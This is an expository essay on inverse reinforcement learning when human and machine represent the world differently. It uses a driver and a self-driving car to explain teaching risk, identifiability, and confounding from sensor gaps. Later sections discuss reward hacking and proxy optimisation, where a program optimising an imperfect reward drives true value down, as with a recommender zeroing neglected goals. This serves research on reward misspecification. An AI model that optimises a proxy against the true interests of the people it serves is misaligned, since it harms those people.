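# Learning a reward from human demonstrations when human and machine represent the world differently

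## Learning a reward from demonstrations, and the example of the driver and the car

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries to infer what a person wants from recordings of their behavior. Engineers use it for tasks that are easier to show than to describe, and driving is the standard example. IRL methods usually assume that the person and the machine describe a situation in the same terms. In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) argued that this assumption is false in many real applications, using the example of a driver and a self-driving car. The driver may judge a situation by high-level features that are meaningful to people, while the car observes it through distance sensors and cameras.

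Suppose a ball rolls into the road from between two parked vans, and the driver brakes hard because a child may run after it. The car's cameras film this, but the program that learns from the drive uses only the car's speed, its lane, and the distance to the next vehicle ahead. In those terms, the car slows from 50 to 20 km/h while the lane is clear for eighty metres. The program might infer that the driver likes to go slowly on an empty street. A car that acted on that conclusion would drive needlessly slowly on empty streets and might fail to brake for the next ball.

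### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually model the problem as a Markov decision process, which describes step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. A state s is the situation at one moment, including where the car is, how fast it is going, and what is around it. An action a is something the driver can do, such as braking or changing lanes. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, and they depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. The reward function R gives each state a number for how good it is by the driver's standards.

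A reward is multiplied by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 0.9^10, or about a third, of its full value. The return of a drive is the sum of its discounted rewards, and an optimal policy has the highest possible average return.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead searches for the reward function that best explains a set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions (Arora and Doshi, 2018, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

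Imitation learning, in which a program copies the driver's actions directly, reproduces her faults along with her skill and copes badly with changed conditions, as Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) observe in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*. A reward function is meant to capture the reason for the behaviour, which generalises better to new conditions. Arora and Doshi note that a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless while the reward behind it stays the same. However, learning a reward requires a model of how people turn rewards into actions, and usually a lot of data. With enough data, the method works at very large scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a route-preference model for Google Maps with 360 million parameters, which its developers fitted to 110 million trips. It improved route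 quality by 16 to 24 percent, and Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application.

Most of the theory uses a simple form of reward. A feature is a measurable property of a state, such as whether the car is in the right lane (1 if yes, 0 if no). Stack k features into a vector φ(s), give each one a weight, and the reward is the weighted sum:

R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

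The weights w represent everything the driver cares about, for instance a large negative number on collisions and a small positive one on the right lane. The learner knows the features and has to find the weights.

The feature expectations of a policy, written μ(π), are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy accumulates on average. With γ = 0.9, a car that never leaves the right lane has a right-lane total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the average return of a policy is the same weighted sum of its totals, w · μ(π). Two policies with the same totals therefore have the same average return, whatever the weights are.

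### Why matching the features is enough, if both sides share them

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a guarantee on this fact. Write μ_E for the expert's feature expectations, and suppose the learner has found a policy π whose own feature expectations lie within a small distance ε of them. Then

|expert's return − learner's return| = |w · μ_E − w · μ(π)|
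≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖ ≤ 1 · ε = ε

The first line rewrites each return as weights times totals. The second uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (the inner product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths) and the convention that the weight vector has length at most 1. The bound holds for every permissible w, so nobody needs to know the true weights. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm may never recover the expert's real reward function; it only needs to match the totals.

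Their algorithm finds such a policy by starting with an arbitrary one. It looks for the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It repeats these steps until no weights let the expert outscore every policy on the list by more than ε. Some mixture of those policies then comes within ε of the expert's totals.

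The experiment used a simulated highway where the car moved at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other cars. Five of the fifteen features described the car's position across the road (three lanes and the verge on either side), and the other ten described the distance to the closest car in the same lane. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. In the "nice" style, the demonstrator avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, and both the demonstrator and the learned controller spent about 60 percent of the time there. The algorithm gave collisions a weight of −0.08. In the "nasty" style, where the aim was to hit as many cars as possible, the weight was +0.23. For a driver who stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other traffic, it was 0.01, close to indifference. The theory doesn't guarantee that the weights will make sense, but in this experiment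 they largely did.

But they made sense because everything the demonstrators were attending to was on the list of fifteen features. The proof uses φ both for what the driver cares about and for what the learner counts, and it works only if the two are the same. None of the fifteen features could register a ball, so a learner with that list could match all its own totals and still drive arbitrarily badly by the driver's standards.

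Abbeel and Ng did allow the true reward to differ from a weighted sum of the features by a small error. The learner's loss is then at most proportional to the largest error in any state. This bound is useful when the omission is minor everywhere, such as a slight dislike of potholes. If the features omit a child in the road, the bound is loose, because the error in that state is enormous, however rare the state is. Haug and colleagues replaced this general allowance with a specific measure, the teaching risk, which expresses how much of the true reward lies in directions the learner cannot perceive.

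Adding features lets the designer express more reward functions, but it also requires more demonstrations. With a separate feature for every combination of state and action, any reward function can be expressed. However, the number of demonstrations that Abbeel and Ng's theorem requires grows slightly faster than the number of features. In their tests on a grid of cells, the algorithm also needed fewer demonstrations when they told it in advance which features carried any reward. Designers therefore have good reason to keep the list of features short, even though this leaves out some that might matter.

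### Allowing for human error

People do not drive optimally, and a method that expected them to would trip over the first clumsy lane change. The usual remedy is to treat the driver as "noisily rational": good drives are more likely than bad ones, but bad ones happen. In the form given in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), the probability of a trajectory τ (one complete sequence of states and actions) is

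P(τ) ∝ exp(β × return of τ)

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If the returns of two possible drives differ by one point, then at β = 0 the person is equally likely to choose either, so the behaviour carries no information about the reward. The probability of choosing the better drive is 73 percent at β = 1 and more than 99 percent at β = 5, and as β grows without limit the person becomes a perfect optimiser. Since β multiplies the return, doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward, and many methods leave β out and let the size of the reward weights represent the person's reliability.

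Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived the exponential form above from the principle of maximum entropy. Many probability distributions over drives reproduce the expert's feature totals, and they chose the one with the highest entropy because it adds no assumptions beyond those totals. They fitted it to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, using 22 features for things like road type, speed and turns. On trips held out for testing, the model's predicted route shared 79 percent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72 percent for a rule that picks the fastest route.

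Some of the remaining distance is surely due to carelessness. But a driver may also know that a street is shut, or have a passenger who wants to stop at a cash machine. Neither fact is among the 22 features, so the model has to treat both detours as noise.

Economists have read the same formula this way for decades. In their models, as Rawat and Rust explain, the person always chooses the best option given everything she knows, and her choices look random to an observer who knows less. Applied to IRL, this means that part of what β absorbs as human error may be information that the machine lacks, an interpretation roboticists do not usually have in mind. To get the formula, though, economists assume that the factors hidden from the observer are independent from one moment to the next and follow one particular distribution, and Rawat and Rust call both assumptions restrictive. Balls in the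 road do not fit these assumptions, because they turn up on residential streets, stay in view for several seconds, and always push the driver towards the brake.

So a well-chosen β reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that setting β too high is especially harmful. This is expected, because a learner that overestimates the driver's rationality has to interpret every slip as a preference. The paper also found that a noisy model with a learned β can approximate many known systematic biases. This approximation has limits, because in the trajectory model above, the next action depends on the current state and not on anything the person did earlier. The model therefore wouldn't use ten identical slips at ten junctions to predict an eleventh.

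### What the inference takes for granted

Bobu and colleagues use notation that makes the underlying assumption explicit. The world is in some state s, which neither the human nor the robot fully perceives. The human receives observations o_H through eyes and ears, and the robot receives observations o_R through its sensors. Each then reduces its observations to a representation, the set of features or internal variables it uses to describe the situation. The human's representation is φ_H(o_H), and the robot's is φ_R(o_R).

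The driver brakes because of how she judges the road, using φ_H(o_H). Her braking is therefore evidence about a reward defined over *her* features, including the possible child. The learner has only φ_R(o_R), so it looks for a reward over speed, lane and distance that would make the same braking sensible. This assumes that she judged the road by the learner's features. When that assumption is wrong, the fitting step can still return the best weights for those features, and they look no different from correct ones.

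Bobu and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred papers on how robots represent their tasks and concluded that designers cannot expect a robot's representation to match a human's automatically. They give a different reason for each type of representation. Raw sensor data may well contain whatever the human uses, but a learner would need a huge and varied set of demonstrations to find it. Hand-chosen features are easier to learn from, but no designer can foresee everything that will matter to a user. A neural network can extract its own features from data, but it is prone to picking up spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in the training data but are unrelated to what the human cares about.

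The 2018 picture of a car that has only distance readings is partly out of date. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that routinely turn camera and laser data into semantic information, and a shift towards single models that map sensor input straight to actions. A present-day car might very well label the ball as a ball, but it could still lack the driver's concept, which was about a child who is not yet in view. Roboticists still treat this mismatch as an open problem. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), for example, starts from robots whose features are missing, too specific or irrelevant to the task, and uses a person's spoken-style corrections to repair those features.

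### Sensor gap, concept gap and construal

Writers often speak of "mismatch" as if it were one problem. It is at least three, and they call for different repairs.

In a *sensor gap*, the demonstrator reacts to something that the learner's sensors do not record. *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift* (Etesami and Geiger, 2020) gives the example of drones that film motorway traffic to collect driving data for self-driving cars. The footage does not show indicator lights, so a driver who sees the car ahead signal and slows down to let it in appears to slow down for no reason. The signal is in φ_H(o_H) but not in o_R, so better processing of the footage is not guaranteed to recover it. Someone has to add a sensor or reason carefully about what it would have recorded.

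The ball is an example of a *concept gap*. The camera's pixels are in o_R, so in principle some calculation on them would yield "a child may be about to step out", or something close to it, but the learner's φ_R does not include that calculation. More sensors would not help, because the learner needs the concept itself, either from a person who teaches it or from data rich enough to learn it from.

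In the remaining case, the human has the simpler representation. For example, a driver is squeezing past an oncoming lorry on a narrow bridge while a cyclist waits at the kerb. She saw him a moment ago, but she is now concentrating on the lorry and plans without considering him, so she passes within a hand's breadth of his elbow. The car's sensors measure the cyclist's position to the centimetre, and its representation has a feature for her distance from him. The learner therefore concludes that she does not mind passing cyclists closely, when in fact she minds very much. Psychologists call the simplified model a person uses for planning a *construal*, and Bobu and colleagues cite evidence that people do build such task-specific models and often ignore what seems irrelevant. The learner needs a better account of what she was considering, because more sensors or concepts would only give it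 more details to assume she had considered.

A real drive can contain all three, and the recording alone may not show which one explains what the driver did. A driver who brakes on a road that looks clear may have seen an indicator that the footage didn't capture or a ball that the features leave out. She may also be thinking only of the junction ahead and not have registered that her light is green.

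### The ambiguity that remains when features are shared

Even a learner that sees what the driver sees, and represents it as she does, usually cannot determine her reward. This problem is older than the problem of differing representations and separate from it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which formally introduced IRL, Ng and Russell set out to characterise all the rewards that make a given policy optimal.

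Many rewards fit the same demonstrations, and some of them are trivial. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the observed one, and multiplying all rewards by ten doesn't change which drive is best. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists both of these, along with the more interesting case where the demonstrations fit two different motives. Suppose a driver always slows down outside a school, and there is always a speed-limit sign outside the school. She may care about the sign or about the children, and both rewards fit her driving even if the learner has a good feature for each. Seeing her drive past a school without a sign would do much to settle the question. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) explains that such gaps in the demonstrations arise in practice when people neglect some features because the task is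 mentally or physically demanding, or when the training situations never bring those features into play.

Other ambiguities remain after any number of demonstrations in the same environment. The best known is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′, where Φ is any function that gives each state a number. Over a whole drive, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which the driver's choices can't change, so the same driving is best with or without them. For example, one reward might give points only for arriving home, while a shaped version might also add points for each kilometre nearer and subtract points for each kilometre further away.

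*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly how ambiguous the reward remains given unlimited data of several kinds. Most of the ambiguity is harmless if the aim is an optimal policy for the same environment, because the rewards that fit the data lead to the same behaviour. It matters more when the learned reward is used in a different environment. If rewards may depend on the state that follows an action, then wherever an action has different effects in the new environment, the old data leave its reward essentially unconstrained. Observing the same person in different environments reduces the ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities can determine the reward up to a constant.

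In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish this ambiguity from an incorrect model of how people's behaviour follows from their rewards, and ask whether a slight error in that model can produce a large error in the inferred reward. In the example of the driver and the car, ordinary ambiguity always leaves the driver's true reward among the candidates, and more demonstrations can rule out only the others. With a sensor gap or a concept gap, her true reward may not be among the candidates at all, because the learner lacks the features to express it. This is misspecification, and more data then make the learner more confident in a reward that is not hers. On the narrow bridge, her true reward may be among the candidates, but the learner rejects it because a driver who cared about cyclists, and had this one in mind,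 would have given him more room.

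## How much a feature the learner cannot see can cost

If the driver's true reward is not among the candidates, the learner will settle on a wrong one. Some wrong rewards are nearly harmless. A car that cannot detect the colour of parked vans will drive as well as one that can, but failing to detect a child is dangerous. Haug and colleagues built a model that quantifies the difference between such cases and is simple enough to work through by hand.

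### The learner's view as a matrix

The model keeps the weighted-sum reward, R(s) = w* · φ(s), where φ holds the driver's features and w* her true weights, scaled to length 1. The learner receives only Aφ(s), where A is a matrix with one row for each feature the learner has. Haug and colleagues call A the learner's worldview. If the driver uses three features and A has the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the learner gets only the first two. A row can also blend features. For example, (0, 0.5, 0.5) gives the average of the second and third, and the learner cannot separate them.

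The matrix does not show why a feature is missing, so a sensor gap and a concept gap look the same in it. It also cannot describe a learner with features that the human lacks, because every row is a combination of the human's own features. It therefore cannot cover the narrow bridge example, where the car represented more than the driver did, or most spurious correlations.

The learner matches feature totals, as in Abbeel and Ng's method, but only the totals it can compute, Aμ(π).

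### A corridor with one visible cell

Haug and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a corridor of five cells, whose rewards from left to right are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At every step the agent has to move one cell left or right, and at either end it can only turn back. It is equally likely to start in any cell. Each cell has its own feature, which is 1 when the agent is there and 0 otherwise, so the five rewards are also the five weights. (Dividing them by 1.58 would give a vector of length 1, but the raw numbers are easier to follow.)

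The best policy heads right and then shuttles between cells 4 and 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, a start in cell 5 is worth

1 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 1 + 0.729 × 0.5 + … = (1 + 0.45) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 7.63

Starting in cell 1 is worth only 3.92 because the agent has to cross the bad cells first. The average over the five starts is 6.20.

Suppose the learner has only the feature for the middle cell, so that A = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The demonstrations then show it only how often the demonstrator is in that cell. Under the best policy, an agent that starts in cell 1, 2 or 3 is in the middle cell only once, and the discounted average over all five starting cells is (0.81 + 0.9 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.54. The mirror-image policy, which heads left and shuttles between cells 1 and 2, has the same average. It earns −6.20, but the learner cannot distinguish it from the best policy using the demonstrations.

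The agent has a real choice only in the three inner cells, so there are eight deterministic policies. They form four mirror pairs, and the learner cannot tell the two policies in a pair apart.

| What the teacher demonstrates | Discounted visits to the middle cell | Its return | Return of its mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head right, then shuttle between cells 4 and 5 | 0.54 | 6.20 | −6.20 |
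| Head for the middle, then shuttle between cells 3 and 4 | 4.65 | 2.09 | −2.09 |
| From cells 1 and 2, shuttle between those two; from anywhere else, head right and shuttle between cells 4 and 5 | 0.20 | 1.33 | −1.33 |
| From cells 1 to 3, shuttle between cells 2 and 3; from cells 4 and 5, shuttle between those two | 2.85 | 1.33 | −1.33 |

A teacher who demonstrates the best policy therefore risks a learner that earns −6.20. If she demonstrates the less ambitious policy in the second row, the learner earns at least −2.09, and Haug and colleagues conclude that this policy is better to demonstrate. The policy in the third row has an even better worst case, −1.33, and no demonstration can improve on that, even if teacher and learner may both act at random. It is an odd policy to teach, because an agent that starts among the bad cells stays there.

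Demonstrating the best behaviour can also teach poorly when the learner has every relevant feature. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) considers a learner with constraints. In one example, an agent collects stars worth 1 and plus signs worth 0.9, and the best policy is to walk to the nearest star and stay there. The learner must avoid certain green cells, so it cannot copy this demonstration. It instead picks the permitted policy whose feature totals come closest to the demonstration's, and earns less than it would have after a different, inferior demonstration. A teacher who knows the constraints never does worse by planning within them. Without that knowledge or any feedback, a teacher can generally do no better than ignore the constraints.

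### Teaching risk

The changes in features that A turns into zero make up its kernel. They are the changes that the learner cannot detect. Teaching risk is the largest amount of true reward that one unit of undetectable change can carry:

ρ(A; w*) = max { w* · v : Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1 }

Geometrically, the risk is the length of the projection of w* onto the kernel. A risk of 0 means no undetectable change affects the reward, and a risk of 1 means only undetectable changes do. In the corridor the risk is 1, because the one cell the learner can see carries no reward.

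Suppose a driver's reward depends on three features: progress along the route, the room the car leaves around harmless clutter such as bin bags, and the room it leaves around a child near the kerb. Let the true weights be w* = (0.6, 0, 0.8), so the driver wants progress, cares more about the child, and does not care about the clutter.

A learner with only the first two features cannot detect a change in the third, so the kernel is the direction (0, 0, 1) and the risk is 0.8. If this learner leaves five units less room around the child than the driver did, it loses 0.8 × 5 = 4 points of true reward, even though its totals for the two features it sees still match the driver's.

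Another learner has two features, progress and the blend (0, 0.8, 0.6), which is roughly "room around things at the kerb" and responds more to clutter than to children. Suppose it leaves three units more room around the bin bags and four units less around the child. The blend changes by 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0, so the learner cannot detect the change, but the true reward falls by 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The change has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the loss per unit is 3.2 / 5 = 0.64, which is the teaching risk. This is only modestly better than 0.8 because, although the blend carries some information about the child, the learner can still give up room around the child for room around the bin bags.

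### What a small risk guarantees

The main theorem of Haug and colleagues turns the risk into a bound on performance. Write d = μ(π_T) − μ(π_L) for the difference between the teacher's and the learner's true feature totals, and suppose the learner has matched what it can see to within ε, so that ‖Ad‖ < ε. Then

|w* · d| < ε / σ(A) + ρ(A; w*) · D

D is the greatest distance between the feature totals of any two policies. σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A scales a change perpendicular to its kernel, so if σ(A) is small, A makes some visible changes very small.

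To derive the bound, split d into a part d_hidden inside the kernel and a part d_seen at right angles to it. Since A turns the hidden part into zero, Ad = Ad_seen, and therefore

‖d_seen‖ ≤ ‖Ad_seen‖ / σ(A) < ε / σ(A)

The weights have length 1, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the seen part changes the true return by less than ε / σ(A). For the hidden part, the definition of teaching risk gives

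|w* · d_hidden| ≤ ρ · ‖d_hidden‖ ≤ ρ · D

Adding the two contributions gives the theorem. If the learner has all the driver's features, A is the identity matrix, σ is 1, and ρ is 0, so the theorem reduces to Abbeel and Ng's guarantee that a learner matching to within ε loses at most ε in reward.

In the corridor, the bound is almost exact. With the weights scaled to length 1, the best policy and its mirror image differ by 7.85 in true return, and the bound is 1 × 8.30.

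The first term can be large even when the teaching risk is 0. Suppose the driving learner receives all three features, but the room around the child is scaled down to a hundredth of its real size. The kernel now contains only the zero vector, so the teaching risk is 0. But σ(A) is 0.01, so a learner that matches its own totals to within 0.05 may be off by almost five units of room around the child, much like the learner that lacked the feature. The learner has to match such a faint feature much more precisely, which takes a great many demonstrations.

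The risk also depends on the units. If someone measures the child's room in half-metres instead of metres, the numbers double and the weight halves. Rescaling the weights to length 1 then lowers the first learner's risk from 0.8 to 0.55. The car is no safer, because the possible totals now spread further in that direction and D may grow to compensate. It makes sense to compare the risks of two learners on the same task, but comparing a risk of 0.3 on one task with 0.5 on another may mean very little.

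### How the best policy looks to the learner

Haug and colleagues also claim, in Proposition 1, that if the teaching risk is above 0, the learner cannot recognise a perfect demonstration as perfect, because the truly best policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. The zero reward has to be an exception, since every policy is optimal under it. If the proposition is right, a program that watches a flawless driver has to infer that she makes mistakes, and a noisily rational model will attribute them to carelessness.

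Their Theorem 2 limits how bad the flawless driver can look. There is some reward in the learner's own features under which she falls short of the optimum by at most

D · ‖A‖ · ρ / √(1 − ρ²)

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any change. The proof removes the hidden part of w* and keeps the rest. Since the driver's policy is the best in true reward, another policy can only beat it on the visible part by losing at least as much on the hidden part, and the hidden part is worth at most ρ · D.

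The shortfall can never exceed D · ‖A‖, so the theorem is informative only if the last fraction is below 1, which requires a risk below about 0.71. The learner with the blended feature has a risk of 0.64, which makes the fraction 0.83. For the learner without any information about the child, the fraction is 1.33, so the bound is uninformative.

### The corners that the proof leaves out

Proposition 1 assumes that the set of feature totals that policies can achieve has a smooth boundary. Haug and colleagues say that they need this assumption only for the proofs. But their model has finitely many states and actions, so the set has corners. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proves that the occupancy measures of all policies, which record how often, with discounting, a policy takes each action in each state, form a polytope, a solid with flat faces.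 Each corner of the polytope belongs to a policy without randomness. Feature totals are weighted sums of these frequencies, so they form a polytope too.

On a polytope Proposition 1 can fail, and the corridor shows how. Let the learner see only the rightmost cell instead of the middle one. Four of the five weights are now partly or wholly beyond its reach, and the teaching risk is 0.77. Yet the best policy is also the one that visits the rightmost cell most often, and no other policy visits it as much. It is therefore exactly optimal under a reward for that cell alone, and a learner that matches the demonstrated total has to reproduce it. The loss is zero, where the main theorem would have allowed 6.4. (Neither that theorem nor Theorem 2 needs the smooth boundary, so both survive.)

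On a smooth boundary, even a slight tilt of the weights moves the best policy a little, but at a corner the same policy stays best while the weights turn through a range of directions. Karwowski and colleagues describe how the best policy switches to a different corner once the angle between the true reward and the proxy (the imperfect reward that the program optimises) passes a threshold. So as a missing feature becomes more important, the loss from leaving it out may stay at zero and then suddenly become large.

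They also measured how often optimising a wrong reward first raises the true return and then lowers it. They drew random environments and pairs of rewards, one true and one proxy, and recorded the true return as the program optimised the proxy harder. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the 30,400 cases. In the others, extra optimisation did not reverse earlier gains, though the final policy may still have been far from the best one.

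### The test on random grids

Haug and colleagues tested the risk on 20-by-20 grids. They divided each grid into two-by-two blocks of cells and gave each block its own feature, for a total of 100 true features with random weights. For every number of learner features from 1 to 100, they drew five random worldview matrices. Each learner tried to match the totals of an optimal policy, and they scored the result from 0 (the worst possible return) to 1 (the best). They repeated this for three discount factors.

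Learners did reliably well when the teaching risk was low, but their performance varied more as the risk rose, with some doing well and others badly at high risk. This is expected, because the teaching risk measures *potential* loss. Performance was often high, with little variation, even at fairly large risks, so the risk is a poor predictor of how much reward any single learner will get. Haug and colleagues conclude that their bound is generally too conservative.

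Part of the reason is probably the number of dimensions. A learner with 50 features in random directions, out of 100, has a risk of about 0.71, the square root of the half it is missing. The bound assumes that all of the learner's error points in the worst direction of a 50-dimensional kernel, but an error in a random direction of that kernel typically has only about a seventh of its length along the worst one. Random worldviews are therefore a mild test in this respect. A designer who forgets the child leaves out one specific thing, so the kernel may have only one dimension and no harmless directions for the error.

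Learners with a high risk did better when the discount factor was larger, that is, when the future counted for more. Haug and colleagues' explanation is that an impatient agent has to know where the nearest rewards are, while a patient one can walk to any good block it knows about. The learner in the corridor has no such alternative, because everything good is on one side. On a street, knowing about a safe place three junctions away doesn't help when the ball rolls out.

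### Worst cases and unknown weights

The corridor also shows how pessimistic the worst case can be. A maximum-entropy learner, which spreads its behaviour as evenly as the matched totals allow, would not favour the best policy over its mirror image. The corridor looks symmetric to this learner, so after any lesson in the table it would go left as readily as right and earn exactly zero on average. The less ambitious demonstration is therefore better only for a teacher who wants protection against the worst case. Wanting that protection is reasonable when there is a child in the road, but the theorem does not show that a teacher should want it.

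In the published reviews of the paper by Haug and colleagues, one reviewer raised a more basic objection, that people use inverse reinforcement learning when w* is unknown, yet computing the teaching risk seems to require w*. The rebuttal eased this concern, and the reviewer raised the score. The other two reviewers thought the problem new and interesting, but one noted that the theory and experiments cover only the linear case, and the other found the experiments unconvincing and asked about a test in a real setting.

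The objection is correct for a learner on its own. A car with only a set of recordings cannot compute its own risk, because it has neither the driver's weights nor a way to tell which directions it fails to detect. Haug and colleagues instead assume a teacher who knows the environment, the true weights and the learner's worldview. She can use the risk to judge how badly a demonstration could mislead the learner and which missing feature would be most worth adding.

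Few human teachers know w*. Abbeel and Ng, who describe themselves as competent drivers, did not believe they could confidently write down a reward function for driving well. A teacher who could write down w* would hardly need demonstrations, because she could give it to the learner as one new feature and bring the risk to zero. Haug and colleagues rule this out by letting her teach only features from a fixed list. Their assumptions fit best when a machine that knows w* teaches a person. They hope the method will eventually serve systems that store expert knowledge as a reward function and teach it to people.

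Rough knowledge of the weights can still put a limit on the risk. If the learner simply lacks some of the driver's features, the squared risk is the missing features' share of the total squared weight. A driver who is sure this share is at most 10 percent knows that the risk is at most 0.32. Even small omissions matter, because a share of 1 percent gives a risk of 0.1.

Karwowski and colleagues' method needs only such an upper limit. The designer states the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true reward, and the program stops optimising as soon as going further could lower the true return for some reward within that angle. (The method first discards the part of each reward that no policy can influence, a correction that the teaching risk lacks.) In their experiments, this always prevented the rise and fall described above, but it also lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward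 on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee no longer holds if the stated angle is too small, which is likely when the designer has forgotten about children altogether.

### Rewards that are not weighted sums

Haug and colleagues left nonlinear rewards to future work. Giving every state its own feature would make any reward linear, but the teacher would then have to know a weight for each state. Abbeel and Ng's allowance for small errors also helps with nonlinear rewards, as long as the error is not large in any state.

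*Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) tests a nonlinear reward in a simple driving simulator. The teacher's reward for driving in the carpool lane is +1, or −5 if police are present. The learner had one feature for the carpool lane and another for police. With a weighted-sum reward it made no progress, whether the teacher chose the demonstrations for it or picked them at random. A learner that could also use the square of a weighted sum, and so had a term for the two features occurring together, did learn the task. The combination of carpool lane and police is in effect a missing feature, and a designer who checks only that every relevant quantity is on the feature list would not notice that it is missing.

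How much harm a missing feature does also depends on whether it competes with the visible ones. In the corridor with the rightmost cell visible, the hidden rewards happened to favour the same behaviour as the visible one. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study the opposite case, where all the things a person values draw on the same limited resources. In their example, a content recommender affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The person values the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. An even split gives 5 to each and a total of 20. If the program optimises only revenue and engagement, each of these rises to about 7.1 and the other two fall to zero. The total is then 14.1, so someone who started near the even split would have been better off without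 the program.

Their general result, which does not require a weighted sum, gives the exact condition under which every incomplete objective can lead to arbitrarily large losses. For any level of value, the possible states that reach it must form a closed and bounded set, so that no attribute can increase or decrease without limit while the person's value stays at or above that level. If that holds and a neglected attribute can fall far enough, optimising any objective that omits it will push the person's value below any given level. This is worse than anything in the model of Haug and colleagues, where the learner has to stay close to the demonstrated totals and losses can never exceed D. Much of the safety of matching probably comes from having to stay close to those totals, and a learner that extracts a reward and then optimises it freely, perhaps in a new town, probably gives up some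 of that safety.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, keep the anchor but drop the linear features. They measure how well the learned reward correlates with the true one in the situations that a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, encounters. Average speed, for instance, is a decent proxy for short commutes as long as people drive as they usually do. The program then maximises the learned reward minus a penalty for departing from the base policy. This gives a provable lower bound on the improvement in true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates the penalty as proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation.

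That factor is closely related to the teaching risk. If the true reward is a weighted sum of features that are uncorrelated and equally variable under the base policy, the two are equal for the best reward the learner can express, so √(1 − r²) = ρ. The correlation is easier to obtain, though, because a person can score a sample of moments without writing down her weights. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and the training of a language model from human feedback, and it improved the true reward in all four. But the penalty compares how often the two policies take each action in each *full* state, so a learner that cannot tell a child from a bin bag cannot compute it. Braking for the child and driving past the bag look to that learner like two responses to the same scene.

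Much of the theory of imitation still assumes that the learner's class of rewards includes the true reward. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) drops the common assumption that the learner can reproduce the expert's policy, but keeps this one. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise bounds the performance gap for every reward in the learner's class, but neither paper's bound covers rewards outside it.

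*RAIL* (2026), which is about programs that copy actions directly, gives a condition that does not involve reward. The gap can be zero if, given what the student observes, the teacher's action does not depend on anything else she observes. A driver can notice the colour of every van and still meet this condition, as long as the colour does not affect her driving. She violates it when two moments look identical to the car and she brakes in only one of them. More training then does not remove the error, and the student's mistakes lead it into situations that the demonstrations never covered and from which it has not learned to recover.

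## When the sensors miss what the driver reacted to

A fact the sensors miss does the most damage when it affects both what the driver does and what happens next. Indicator lights, which are missing from Etesami and Geiger's drone footage, are a good example. Suppose a driver in the fast lane is catching up with a car in the slow lane. If that car signals, she brakes and it pulls out in front of her; otherwise, she accelerates past it. Suppose the car signals in half of these encounters.

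| Indicator light (not in the footage) | Driver | Other car | Share of encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Brakes | Pulls out | 50% |
| Off | Accelerates | Stays in its lane | 50% |

In the footage, no car ever pulls out in front of a driver who is accelerating. It is tempting to conclude that accelerating keeps other cars in their lane. But a self-driving car that always accelerated would have a car pull out in front of it half the time, because the light comes on half the time whatever the self-driving car does. In symbols,

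P(pulls out | accelerates) = 0, but P(pulls out | do(accelerate)) = 0.5

The "do" marks an action that someone imposes from outside, rather than one the driver chose for her own reasons. The light is a confounder, a variable that influences both the action and the outcome and so creates a misleading correlation between them. With a hundred times more footage, the result would still be zero.

A program that copies the driver but has no more information than the drone will brake in half of its encounters, at random. In a quarter of all encounters it accelerates towards a car that is pulling out, and in another quarter it brakes when no car is pulling out.

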